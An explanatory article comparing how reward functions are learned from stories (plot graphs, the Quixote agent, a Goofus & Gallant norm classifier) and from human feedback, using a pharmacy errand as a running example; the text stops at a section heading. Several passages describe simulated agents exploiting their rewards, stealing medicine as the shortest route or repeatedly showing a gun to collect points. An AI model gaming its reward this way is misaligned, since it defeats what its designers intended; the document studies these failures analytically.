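# Learning reward functions from stories versus from human feedback

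## Two kinds of evidence about what people want

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from evidence, so that nobody has to write it all down in advance. Some of that evidence already exists in the fables, news reports, children's comics and everyday accounts of conduct that people have produced for one another. Human feedback, by contrast, has to be collected by asking people to judge what a particular system has done. Researchers have used both to teach artificial agents norms, which are a group's shared expectations about how to act in a kind of situation.

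### The prescription errand

Suppose someone sends a robot to a pharmacy to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot can queue and pay, or it can grab the medicine and run. A 2016 Georgia Tech press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, used this example to introduce the work of university researchers Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison.

A robot can learn by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect the largest total. The numbers come from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to states of the world or to actions. The robot learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

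Suppose the designer awards 20 points for getting the medicine home and subtracts one point for every action, to encourage speed. If queueing and paying takes twelve actions and stealing takes five, buying the medicine earns 8 points and stealing it earns 15. A robot that learns well under this rule will steal, because the rule includes no penalty for theft.

In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) simulated the errand in a small town with a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. To buy the strong medicine, the agent has to withdraw money and see a doctor, whose examination fails a quarter of the time. It can also steal what it needs. Harrison and Riedl observe that an agent rewarded only for getting the strong medicine would tend to steal, because stealing takes the fewest actions.

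The designer could add a penalty for theft, but would then need others for pushing in front of an elderly customer, pocketing the wrong change, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), following Nate Soares, argue that specifying values directly is very hard because an open world holds infinitely many undesirable outcomes.

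### Inferring a reward from choices

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addressed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is the reverse of reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds a policy. A customer who queues and pays, for example, gives evidence of what the designer left out of the reward. She gave up seven points' worth of time by not stealing, so if she chose well, theft must carry a penalty of at least 7.

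People do not always choose well, and many methods allow for this with a noisy-choice model, which psychologists and economists also use. The probability that a person picks an option c is proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward. Written out in full:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ that was open to the person. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. Suppose the true penalty for theft is 9 points, so that theft is worth 6 and the honest errand 8. With β at 1, the model predicts that people choose honestly about 88 percent of the time. If the gap between the options were one point instead of two, the figure would be 73 percent. How often people slip is therefore evidence of how much they think is at stake,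 provided one knows β. (Halving β and doubling every reward would produce exactly the same choices.)

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one formula covers many kinds of evidence that researchers had handled separately. Applying it requires the set of options the person was choosing from and a mapping from those options to things the robot might do. In a comparison, the options are explicit, because the person is shown two behaviours and asked which is better. In a demonstration, the person picks one course of action out of all those she could have taken, though nobody lists them. Someone who corrects the robot by pushing its arm aside has chosen that push over every other push, and the robot can work out what its whole movement would have looked like with the push included. Switching the robot off is also a choice, since the person could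 have let it carry on.

Spoken instructions fit too, and they show why the options matter. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a speaker who wanted it to stand still would have used other words, so the instruction is evidence that she wants something more. Each such choice changes the robot's estimate of the reward, and the robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying the probabilities. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is the set of options, which is not listed anywhere. If the robot is wrong about what else the person could have done, it will draw the wrong conclusion from what she did.

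### Why several rewards fit the same evidence

The customer in the queue showed that the penalty for theft is at least 7 points, but a penalty of either 8 or 8,000 would explain her behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every behaviour optimal because none is better than any other.

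More data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. Suppose the robot gains 5 extra points whenever it enters the pharmacy and loses 5 whenever it leaves. These cancel out over every completed errand, so the best course of action stays the same, and nobody watching the robot's behaviour could detect the change. In general, one can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with a proof that, for noisy choosers in a known environment, this is essentially the only ambiguity that behaviour leaves. More remains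 undetermined for a chooser who never errs, because her choices show which option is best but not by how much.

The ambiguity is often harmless. If the robot will work in the same pharmacy where it watched the customer, a penalty of 8 and a penalty of 8,000 both make it queue. But in a pharmacy where the honest errand takes fifteen actions, a robot that learned a penalty of 8 will steal, because theft earns 7 points and honesty earns 5. Skalse and colleagues prove a severe version of this problem. When rewards depend on the state an action leads to, the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one.

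Comparisons can supply what the customer's behaviour left out, because people can rank two courses of action that nobody would demonstrate. For example, people could be asked whether they would rather the robot stole the medicine or came home without it. Coming home without it after four actions scores −4. If people prefer that to theft, the penalty for stealing must be at least 19, a minimum that a year of watching honest customers would not have revealed. With that penalty, the robot will queue in the slower pharmacy as well.

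Comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined. They reveal only differences in reward, so scores of 3 and 1 for two answers fit as well as 103 and 101, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fixing the reward of one reference action removes this ambiguity, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Surprisingly, in the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons determine the reward more tightly than perfect ones. A perfect judge reveals only the order of the options, while a judge who errs more on close calls also reveals how close they are. This holds only if people's errors follow the assumed formula, and they acknowledge that real data are unlikely to match such assumptions perfectly.

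Which of the two kinds of evidence is more useful depends on how much of each one can collect. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how far each kind shrinks the set of possible rewards, using small simulated grids and an idealised expert teacher. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations shrank the set most, because one demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited queries, comparisons shrank it most. The value of comparisons depended heavily on which pairs were compared. In a grid with lava to avoid, randomly chosen pairs of routes rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so many of the comparisons were close to useless. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulations, where demonstrations were the best thing to ask for early on and comparisons were better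 later, for fine adjustment.

### What sets a story apart

All of this assumes that the person chose a behaviour because she thought it was better by the standard the robot is supposed to learn. In a story, that assumption can fail for both the character, who chooses what to do, and the author, who chooses what to tell. The character has his own reasons for acting, and the author may want to amuse, warn, or sell copies. For example, a thief in a novel robs a pharmacy for money, and the novelist describes it because readers enjoy robberies. Neither choice necessarily expresses approval of robbing pharmacies.

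Riedl is more hopeful about authors. Storytellers "really cannot help but to instill" the values they cherish, he told the American radio programme Science Friday, and they put those values into their protagonists. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), he therefore treats characters' actions as demonstrations of appropriate behaviour in hypothetical situations. He also points out that a story can state what a character is thinking, which an observer in the queue cannot see.

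Riedl acknowledges in the same paper that stories are selective. Writers leave out what readers already know, and a story worth telling is in some sense an outlier. A news report of a bank robbery gives the details that made it newsworthy and skips what all bank robberies have in common, while ordinary errands are rarely written about at all. A system would therefore make serious mistakes if it treated how often an event appears in stories as a measure of how often it happens in life, or of how acceptable it is. Riedl suggests asking people to write typical stories, or inferring that an event presented as surprising departs from a norm.

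The choice of stories also affects what a learner gets from them. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, collected accounts of a bank robbery from online workers and used them to train simulated characters to carry out a robbery. They counted a character's behaviour as successful if it matched a plot from the collection. That goal is sensible for a video game, but it shows that the procedure rewards whatever the stories contain, and that any approval of the behaviour has to come from the person who picked the stories.

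### Three things called learning from stories

The phrase covers three procedures that produce quite different things. Harrison and Riedl extract sequences of events from many accounts of the same errand and build a plot graph, a map of which events may follow which. They reward the agent for moving along this graph. The stories define a space of acceptable behaviour, and the agent looks for an efficient path within it rather than trying to reproduce every story, as it would under inverse reinforcement learning. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach with a single example story, rewarding the agent as its surroundings come to resemble the world of the story. Both methods produce an explicit reward function.

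Frazier and colleagues instead train a classifier to judge conduct. They use *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character in each panel shows whether the behaviour is proper. The classifier takes a sentence describing an action and labels it as in keeping with social norms or against them. It does not by itself determine what an agent should do at the pharmacy, but a designer can use its labels to push an agent towards some actions and away from others.

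Much of the recent work takes a different approach, using language models. These models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and a model that answers as an assistant is in effect predicting what such an assistant would write. Further training on stories in which AI characters behave well may therefore make good behaviour a more likely continuation. The stories change the model's predictions but don't produce a reward function, so there is no explicit score to show how heavily theft is penalised.

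### Three positions

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence to rely on more. Riedl and Harrison (2016) argue for stories in the conference paper *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*. They reason that programmers cannot list all of a culture's values, so a machine will have to learn them, and that stories contain many values people follow without stating them.

Other researchers ask people directly, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a model to people's judgments of a system's outputs, then train the system to score well on that model. Liu and colleagues explain that this is practical because it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The judgments are also about the system's own behaviour rather than a character's behaviour as described by an author.

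The remaining position is to use both stories and human feedback. Frazier and colleagues offer their story-trained judge as a complement to learning from demonstrations and preferences. They argue that demonstrations take time to provide, that an agent that learns while acting may do harm before it has seen enough of them, and that it is difficult to demonstrate *not* doing something. Under their proposal, an agent would start with a strong prior belief, drawn from stories, about which actions are acceptable, and would then need less teaching from people.

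## The case for stories: turning plots into rewards

### A substitute for the missing manual

Riedl writes that in a perfect world, humanity would come with a user manual that one could scan into a computer. No such manual exists, and he considers writing one intractable for any domain as complex as the real world. Even narrow situations take many rules. In *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues cite a simple model of restaurant behaviour that used 87 hand-written rules and a simulation game about a prom that required 5,000.

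Riedl proposes using the collected fiction of different cultures in place of the manual. Some stories teach values openly, such as the tale of George Washington confessing that he chopped down a cherry tree. Riedl thinks stories meant only to entertain are useful too, because their protagonists act on the values of the culture they live in, whether they are saving the world or eating at a restaurant. A film about a couple falling in love may incidentally teach restaurant customs by showing the couple waiting for a table, ordering before they eat and paying before they leave.

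Riedl and Harrison describe such values as tacitly held, which makes stories attractive as evidence. To write rules for a robot, a person must first notice each norm, and people seldom notice the ones they follow without thinking. But the same person describing a trip to the pharmacy will probably mention the queue. Telling a story also takes no training. Harrison told the Atlanta radio station WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that instilling values through demonstrations or critique would take a great deal of human work, whereas stories are plentiful.

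A machine could not work out these norms by reasoning alone. *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence* (Li, 2015) gives the example of greeting someone with a handshake or a bow. The choice may once have had a good reason, such as hygiene, but that reason may no longer exist. An agent that reasoned only from present circumstances could therefore not arrive at the custom, and would have to learn it from what people do.

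### From sixty stories to one graph

The first half of the method is Scheherazade, a program that Boyang Li built with Riedl and others at Georgia Tech, originally to generate fiction. The 2013 paper *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* presented it as a way to produce stories about situations that no programmer had modelled by hand. The program learns a plot graph of each situation instead.

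The process starts with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read a short description of a situation and write an account of it in 10 to 20 sentences, for between 60 cents and a dollar. The instructions are strict because the software could not process ordinary prose. Each sentence should describe one action with one verb, in the past tense. The characters have fixed names, so the program doesn't have to identify whom "she" refers to. For a bank robbery, Li collected 60 stories about John the robber and Sally the teller.

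Next, the program groups sentences that describe the same event. One worker may write that Sally called the police and another that she phoned them. The program scores each pair of sentences by comparing their grammar, the meanings of their words and their positions in the story. Position helps it tell similar events apart, such as waiting in line at a cinema for tickets and later for popcorn. Each cluster of similar sentences becomes an event, and the program discards sentences that fit no cluster. More than a fifth of the sentences in the robbery stories belonged to no event. About 85 percent of the links the program made between robbery sentences were correct, but it found only 59 percent of the links it should have made.

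The program then works out the order of events by noting which came first whenever two occur in the same story. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) describes keeping an order if its frequency passes a threshold. Li's later thesis uses a statistical test instead. Suppose n stories contain both event A and event B, and k of them put A first. The confidence that A comes before B is the probability that n tosses of a fair coin would give fewer than k heads. Li set the confidence threshold at 0.75 for the robbery graph in the thesis.

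This test gives little weight to an order supported by few stories. If only one story contains both events, their order has a frequency of 100 percent but a confidence of only 0.5, because a single coin toss comes up heads half the time. With many stories, the test accepts even a modest majority. If 36 stories out of 60 put A first, the confidence is about 0.92, and "A before B" becomes a rule of the graph even though the other 24 put B first. The program can also restore an order that fell short of the threshold if that brings the distance between events in the graph closer to their average distance in the stories.

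Some events are alternatives. John may pull out a gun or hand Sally a note, but few storytellers have him do both. To find such pairs, the program calculates the mutual information between two events, which measures how much the presence or absence of one reveals about the other:

MI(A, B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here a and b are each 1 if the corresponding event occurs in a story and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all four combinations. If the gun appeared in half the stories and the note in the other half, the mutual information would be about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05. Two events that always occur together also have high mutual information, so the program also checks whether the presence of one predicts the absence of the other. If both conditions hold, it marks the events as mutually exclusive.

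These rules can contradict each other. If the graph requires A to come before B but also marks them as exclusive, B can never happen, because A must happen first and then rules B out. Li resolves this by making A optional, so a story may skip it, and B conditional, so it can occur only if A was skipped. The program leaves A as it is if another route to B avoids the problem.

Li and colleagues' 2012 graph of the bank robbery contains 31 events. They built it with an order threshold of 0.6, after correcting the sentence clusters by hand. In one path through the graph, John enters the bank, sees Sally, waits in line and approaches her. Five events can follow, including Sally greeting John, John pulling out a gun and John handing over a note. If he pulls out the gun, the program deletes the note and several events that depend on it. It also deletes Sally's greeting, which was optional and which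 nobody would expect at that point. The graph allows at least 149,148 different sequences, compared with the 60 that people wrote.

Those sequences need to make sense because a bad graph would produce a bad reward. Li asked online judges to edit 100 generated robbery stories until they were coherent, and compared the edits with those made to the human-written stories and to random sequences of the same events. Judges deleted an average of 0.76 events from each generated story, 0.30 from each human one and 2.29 from each random one. The order of events was a bigger problem, with judges moving an average of 4.88 events in each generated story, 0.57 in each human one and 14.67 in each random one. The generated stories were almost twice as long as the human ones, which explains part of the difference, but the number of moves per event was still about five times higher.

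The 2013 paper calls generated stories comparable in quality to simple ones by untrained writers. Li's figures support this for the choice of events, but much less for their order. About a third of the judges' moves produced an order that the graph also permits, which suggests the graph was too loose there and allowed both the order they rejected and the one they preferred. The rest broke the graph's rules, which suggests it was too strict there, although Li suspects judges made some changes for style rather than sense.

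### How Quixote turns the graph into a reward

Harrison and Riedl's system Quixote converts the plot graph from Scheherazade into a tree in which each path from root to leaf is one permitted sequence of events. The agent then learns by trial and error in a simulated world. It receives a positive reward for each action that advances it along a branch and loses a point for every other action.

The agent's observations include its position in the tree. A reinforcement learner normally chooses an action based only on the current situation, but whether leaving the pharmacy is acceptable depends on whether the agent has already paid, which its position in the tree shows. Tracking this position also keeps the agent from walking in and out of a building forever to collect a reward for each entry. In Quixote, entering moves the agent to a new point in the tree, where entering again may earn nothing.

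Storytellers do not know the layout of the simulated town, so they write that John went to the bank without listing each turn, and the agent has to find its own way between events. Harrison and Riedl use Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after each attempt. At first the agent acts mostly at random, and over many thousands of attempts it settles on the actions with the highest estimates.

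### The prescription errand with story rewards

A small invented example shows how the two systems work together. Suppose six people write about collecting a prescription, and every story contains the same five events: the customer queues, shows the prescription, pays, takes the medicine and leaves. The order of events varies slightly between stories.

| Order | Stories that agree | Share | Confidence | Above 0.75? |
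|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue before showing the prescription | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Show the prescription before paying | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Pay before taking the medicine | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.66 | No |
| Pay before leaving | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Yes |

If all six stories agree on the remaining pairs, the graph requires the customer to queue, show the prescription, then pay and take the medicine in either order, and then leave. Neither of the two permitted sequences includes theft, because nobody wrote about it.

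As before, buying the medicine takes twelve actions and stealing it takes five. Suppose each event in the graph earns 10 points when it advances the plot, and any other action loses 1 point. The honest agent completes five events and takes seven other actions, so it earns 50 − 7 = 43 points. The thief completes none of the events in a permitted order and loses 5 points.

A subtler thief might queue, show the prescription, take the medicine and walk out without paying, which saves one action. The first three events earn 30 points, but leaving no longer advances the plot, because the graph requires payment first. Eight unrewarded actions bring the total down to 22, well below 43. The method's main strength is that by rewarding a short list of expected acts, the designer can discourage tricks like this one without having to think of them all.

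However, the reward function has no specific penalty for theft. The agent loses one point per action when it steals, the same as for a step to the left, and is deterred only by the story reward it would miss. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on the number the designer picked. If each event earned 0.3 points instead of 10, the honest errand would score −5.5 and theft −5, so the agent would steal. At 10 points, the honest errand scores higher until it involves 55 unrewarded actions, when the totals are equal. Harrison and Riedl count it as an advantage that the agent can leave the plot when another route reaches the goal more efficiently, but theft is such a route. The stories determine which events earn a reward and in what order, but not how large the reward should be, just as a customer's behaviour did not determine how large the penalty for theft should be.

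### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl first tested the idea in their simulated pharmacy town. They drew its plot graph by hand instead of learning it from stories. The graph generated 213 permitted stories, which formed a tree of 827 points. They also matched the events in the tree to the simulator's states by hand.

Each new event earned a base reward of 10 multiplied by the share of the 213 stories that included it, on the reasoning that storytellers include important events more often. Every other state earned −1. Harrison and Riedl report that they know of no definitive way to set the base reward, that 10 gave acceptable behaviour in practice, and that the right value probably depends on the environment.

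After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic to be examined, to the bank for money, to the pharmacy for the strong medicine, and then home. When the examination at the clinic failed, it still got the money but went to the doctor's office before the pharmacy. When both examinations failed, it bought the weak medicine, which needs no prescription. It did not steal in any of these cases, and each route fell within the graph.

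The result shows that rewards of this form can steer an agent through setbacks and keep it within a set of acceptable plots. A researcher drew the graph, so the result is not evidence that stories can supply it. Harrison and Riedl's statement that an agent trained without the story rewards would be inclined to steal is a sound argument, but they did not report training such an agent for comparison.

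### Robbery World

The second study closed some of these gaps. Harrison and Riedl used Li's 60 commissioned robbery stories and automated most of the translation from text to reward. Their simulator, Robbery World, contains John, Sally and the police, with 97 possible actions among them. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies.

This time they did train agents without stories, using two simple rewards. When any ending earned the reward, the police turned up at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward depended on John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the cash and left, without interacting with anyone. These plots are efficient, but they don't resemble any robbery the storytellers described.

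To use the stories, Quixote had to match actions in the simulator to events in the text. It represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and added these lists up for each sentence and for the label of each action. An action matched an event if its label was similar enough, on average, to the sentences in that event's cluster. Quixote removed any event that matched no action. The reward was 2 points times the similarity score for an action that advanced the plot, and −1 point for any other action.

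When Harrison and Riedl made the matches by hand, the characters acted out one of the plots from the collection. The automatic matches gave mixed results:

| Similarity required | Plots remaining | What the characters did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | Followed a plot, but without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | Behaved much as they did with hand-made matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | Technically followed a plot, but John kept showing Sally the gun |

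At the strictest setting, the software found no match between the police's actions and the events that involved them, so the police dropped out of the plot. At the loosest setting, it matched events to actions that did not correspond to them. No action in the simulator corresponds to "John sees Sally", for instance, but the program accepted any action that scored above the threshold. It matched many events to the action of showing Sally the gun, so John earned points for doing it repeatedly.

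All three automatic settings met Harrison and Riedl's criterion of success, since the behaviour matched a plot in the collection. They acknowledge that most people would find the behaviour at the 0.6 setting unnatural. The failure is more serious than odd behaviour in a game, because an error in matching words to actions caused the agent to be rewarded for brandishing a weapon. A similar error in the prescription errand could remove payment from the graph because the stories' wording was too far from the simulator's label. The agent would then have no reason to pay, even if every storyteller had mentioned paying.

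### Stories written to order

Riedl's argument is about fables, novels and films, but neither experiment used any. Paid workers wrote the robbery stories after receiving the topic, the characters and instructions on grammar. Li and colleagues reasonably note that it would be hard to learn how a cinema date goes from news articles, and that how-to websites leave out very common situations. Riedl told WABE that AI could not yet truly understand the novels and films people produce. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, but the 2016 experiments cannot show how well the method would work on a novel.

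The commissioned stories do support part of the argument. Nobody asked the workers to state norms, yet their accounts contained enough shared expectations to build a usable graph. The cost was also low, with Li estimating that 60 to 80 stories, at about $36 to $80 in total, are enough for a graph of 40 to 50 events. However, that covers only one situation, which someone has to choose and describe to the workers. Li and colleagues add that the method suits topics where ordinary people generally agree on the main events.

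Li found that writers tend to leave out very obvious steps, even when instructed not to, which is awkward for a method that relies on stories to supply tacit knowledge. In accounts of a restaurant visit, people mentioned either finding a table or sitting down, because one almost always follows the other. Li used this example in later instructions to discourage omissions, with limited effect. If the most obvious steps are the most likely to be left out, so are the norms that everybody takes for granted. A step missing from one story may appear in another, so the method can still work, but the omissions weaken the claim that people will reveal their unstated norms just by describing what happens.

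### What is usual and what is right

Even a complete graph would record only what people usually do. Riedl acknowledged this in a comment reprinted in a forum post, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. He said that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating the stories it received, and has not learned the lesson "do not steal". An agent that had learned the lesson could apply it in a shop, a library or someone's house, whereas Quixote's preference applies only to the particular events of one errand.

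The size of the rewards has the same limitation. In Pharmacy World, an event's weight was the share of stories that included it, so Quixote treated more frequent events as more important. One of Li's example graphs, also set in a pharmacy, includes both paying and taking the receipt. If storytellers mentioned the two equally often, Quixote would reward them equally, although forgetting a receipt is harmless and forgetting to pay is theft. An agent that stopped to help a customer who had fallen would even lose a point for each action, as it would for stealing, unless enough storytellers had included such an accident.

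Riedl told Georgia Tech that the method was best suited to robots that have a limited purpose but must deal with people to achieve it, and called it a primitive first step towards general moral reasoning. For such robots, the usual way of doing something is often a good guide. Most people who collect a prescription pay for it, for example. To go further, an agent needs evidence that separates acceptable conduct from merely common conduct. Md Sultan Al Nahian's doctoral thesis at the University of Kentucky, *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories* (2023), took that direction. It used naturally occurring stories to train a model to classify behaviour as normative or not, and used the model's output as a separate reward alongside the reward for completing the task.

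## The case for trained judges of conduct

One way to teach an agent to tell acceptable conduct from merely common conduct is to train a model on descriptions of good and bad behaviour so that it can label new descriptions as acceptable or unacceptable. An agent working on another task can then check each possible action against the model. Researchers call such a model a normative prior because it favours some actions over others before the agent has tried any of them.

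In the prescription errand, the designer would leave the original reward unchanged, and the model would separately rate "he took the medicine and ran" as unacceptable. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) see two advantages in this separation. The designer can concentrate on measuring performance on the task and leave norms to the model. The model also needs training only once, so nobody has to demonstrate good behaviour separately for the pharmacy, the bank and the post office.

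### A comic strip that supplies its own labels

Stories rarely include explicit judgments of their characters' actions, so there is little labelled text to train on. Frazier and colleagues used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic in the children's magazine *Highlights*, and labelled Gallant's actions normative and Goofus's non-normative. They took only the text of strips from 1995 to 2017, so that the social conventions would be fairly recent, and collected 1,387 sentences. They replaced the names with pronouns because a classifier could otherwise have scored perfectly by detecting the word "Goofus".

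Several classifiers were trained on half of the sentences and tested on the other half. The best was built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text, and it labelled 90.8 percent of the unseen sentences correctly. Without training on the comic, BERT scored only 61.4 percent. The two labels were about equally common, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. A network designed to detect positive and negative sentiment scored 75.4 percent after training on the same sentences.

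Frazier and colleagues also asked 20 people to label sentences from the comic, and the participants' accuracy was 0.818. The classifier did better, but accuracy here meant matching the cartoonists' labels. A model trained on nearly 700 sentences from the strip can learn its patterns, whereas the participants had to rely on their own sense of what is proper.

### Testing the classifier on other stories

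A normative prior is useful only if it works on material unlike its training text. Frazier and colleagues tested theirs on two other collections. They took one from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and removed the racist and misogynistic entries. They took the other from plot summaries of science fiction series and films on fan websites. Five online workers labelled each item. The researchers discarded items on which the workers disagreed too much, leaving 555 phrases from *Plotto* and 445 from science fiction.

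Workers taking the survey were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. That is closer to asking what is usual than what is right, so some of the classifier's errors may reflect a difference between the two sets of labels.

| Collection | Best accuracy without further training | Best accuracy after training on the new collection | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label |
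|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 0.741 | 0.838 | about 0.74 |
| Science fiction | 0.731 | 0.874 | about 0.63 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of truly positive items that it finds. Together, these figures imply that about 74 percent of the *Plotto* phrases had the same label, so a program that gave every phrase that label would have matched the best classifier's accuracy.

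Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. The Matthews correlation corrects for this by using all four possible outcomes. TP and TN are the numbers of positive and negative items the classifier labels correctly, FP is the number of negatives it labels positive, and FN is the number of positives it labels negative:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

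The result is 1 for perfect labelling, 0 for labels unrelated to the truth and −1 for labels that are always wrong. Per 1,000 phrases, the reported figures for BERT on *Plotto* work out roughly as follows, with the rarer label as the positive one:

| | Classifier chose the rarer label | Classifier chose the commoner label |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer label was correct | 137 | 119 |
| Commoner label was correct | 140 | 604 |

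The classifier was right 741 times, with a Matthews correlation of 0.338. Always guessing the more common label would be right 744 times, but it would find none of the 256 rarer cases, and its Matthews correlation would be 0 by convention. The classifier found just over half of the rarer cases, with a similar number of false alarms, so some of what it learned from the comic transferred to *Plotto*. On science fiction, the best correlation without further training was 0.427, compared with 0.818 on the comic itself.

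Further training on the new collection raised the best correlations to 0.552 for *Plotto* and 0.747 for science fiction. But Frazier and colleagues wanted a prior for tasks where nobody has collected labels, so the relevant figures are the lower ones from before this training.

The 2021 follow-up overstates the classifier's accuracy. Al Nahian and colleagues report that it reached 83 and 85 percent on the two collections without further training. The tables in the 2019 study by Frazier and colleagues, and in the version published in 2020, give at most 74.1 and 73.1 percent for that case. Accuracies exceed 80 percent only after further training. The difference matters because the follow-up used the classifier to guide agents in unfamiliar settings without further training.

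### Three worlds for an agent with a normative prior

Al Nahian and colleagues built three small text games in which the agent reads a list of permitted commands and picks one. In Playground World, the agent belongs to a sports team and has to collect its gear, attend a meeting and go out to play. It can also help or interrupt its teammates, but it doesn't have to do either.

In Superhero World the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender, or it can beat the informant and shoot the robber. The violent route is shorter. Clerk World is a post office where the agent earns points for stamping forms. Each time it helps a customer or a colleague, it loses the chance to earn points for one of the forms.

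The classifier was built to rate sentences, but the agent acted through commands such as "aid", so fifty online workers wrote descriptions of how someone in the agent's role would carry out each action. The researchers kept three descriptions per action, and each time the agent acted, the program picked one at random for the classifier to rate. The classifier produced two numbers, L_norm for acceptable and L_¬norm for unacceptable, with a higher number meaning greater confidence.

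The study compared three ways of using these numbers:

| Agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| GG-pos | R = R_env × L_norm |
| GG-mix | R = R_env × (L_norm − L_¬norm) |
| GG-shaped | L′_a = L_a × (L_norm − L_¬norm) |

R_env is the reward from the game, and R is the reward the agent learns from. GG-pos and GG-mix change R. GG-shaped leaves R alone and adjusts L_a, the agent's score for action a, before the agent chooses an action. Other researchers had developed this method, called policy shaping, to let people advise a learning agent. A fourth agent uses only the game's reward.

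All four agents eventually earned the full task reward in Playground World and Superhero World. The task-only agent preferred the violent route in Superhero World, as the designers had expected. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. Their rules suit this game because they multiply the reward for completing each part of the task by the rating of the action that completes it, so a better-rated action earns more reward. GG-shaped chose peaceful actions more than half the time, but not consistently.

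In Clerk World, by contrast, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the reward for good behaviour was too small to make up for the lost forms. The printed formulas offer a simpler explanation. Helping a customer earns nothing from the game, and the formulas multiply that zero by the rating, so the agent gets no credit for helping. But the formulas do not explain the result in Playground World, where about 40 percent of the actions counted for GG-pos were normative ones that the task did not require, even though these also earned nothing from the game.

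The GG-shaped agent helped people in Clerk World. Al Nahian and colleagues report that it was consistently two to six times more normative than the alternatives but earned only about 40 percent of the highest task score observed. They suggest scaling the classifier's output to adjust how much the agent helps. They also note that a fall in task reward late in training did not come from an increase in normative actions, so helping people may not explain all of the lost score.

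### How the classifier rated the actions

The ratings of individual actions are less encouraging than the agents' behaviour. These are averages over the workers' descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
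| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated shooting the robbers as almost neutral, and slightly better than asking them to surrender. It rated making fun of others as clearly acceptable. It also rated walking north, south, east or west as unacceptable, and going south as worse than beating an informant. *Goofus & Gallant* contains no bank robberies, so some errors in Superhero World were likely. But mocking others is the sort of behaviour the comic is meant to discourage, and Al Nahian and colleagues had designed Playground World to resemble the comic.

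The wording of a description also changed what the agent did. Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix in Superhero World three times, changing only the set of descriptions for the actions. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier mislabelled some actions, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent behaviour.

Harrison and Riedl's robbery experiment had a related weakness. Errors in matching story events to game actions led John to keep showing Sally the gun. Both systems need a step that connects the agent's actions to language, and mistakes in that step reach the agent as rewards or advice. A robot in a real pharmacy would have to describe its own actions, and it could describe the same act as "he collected the medicine" or "he took the medicine without paying".

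### A shaping rule that can reverse the advice

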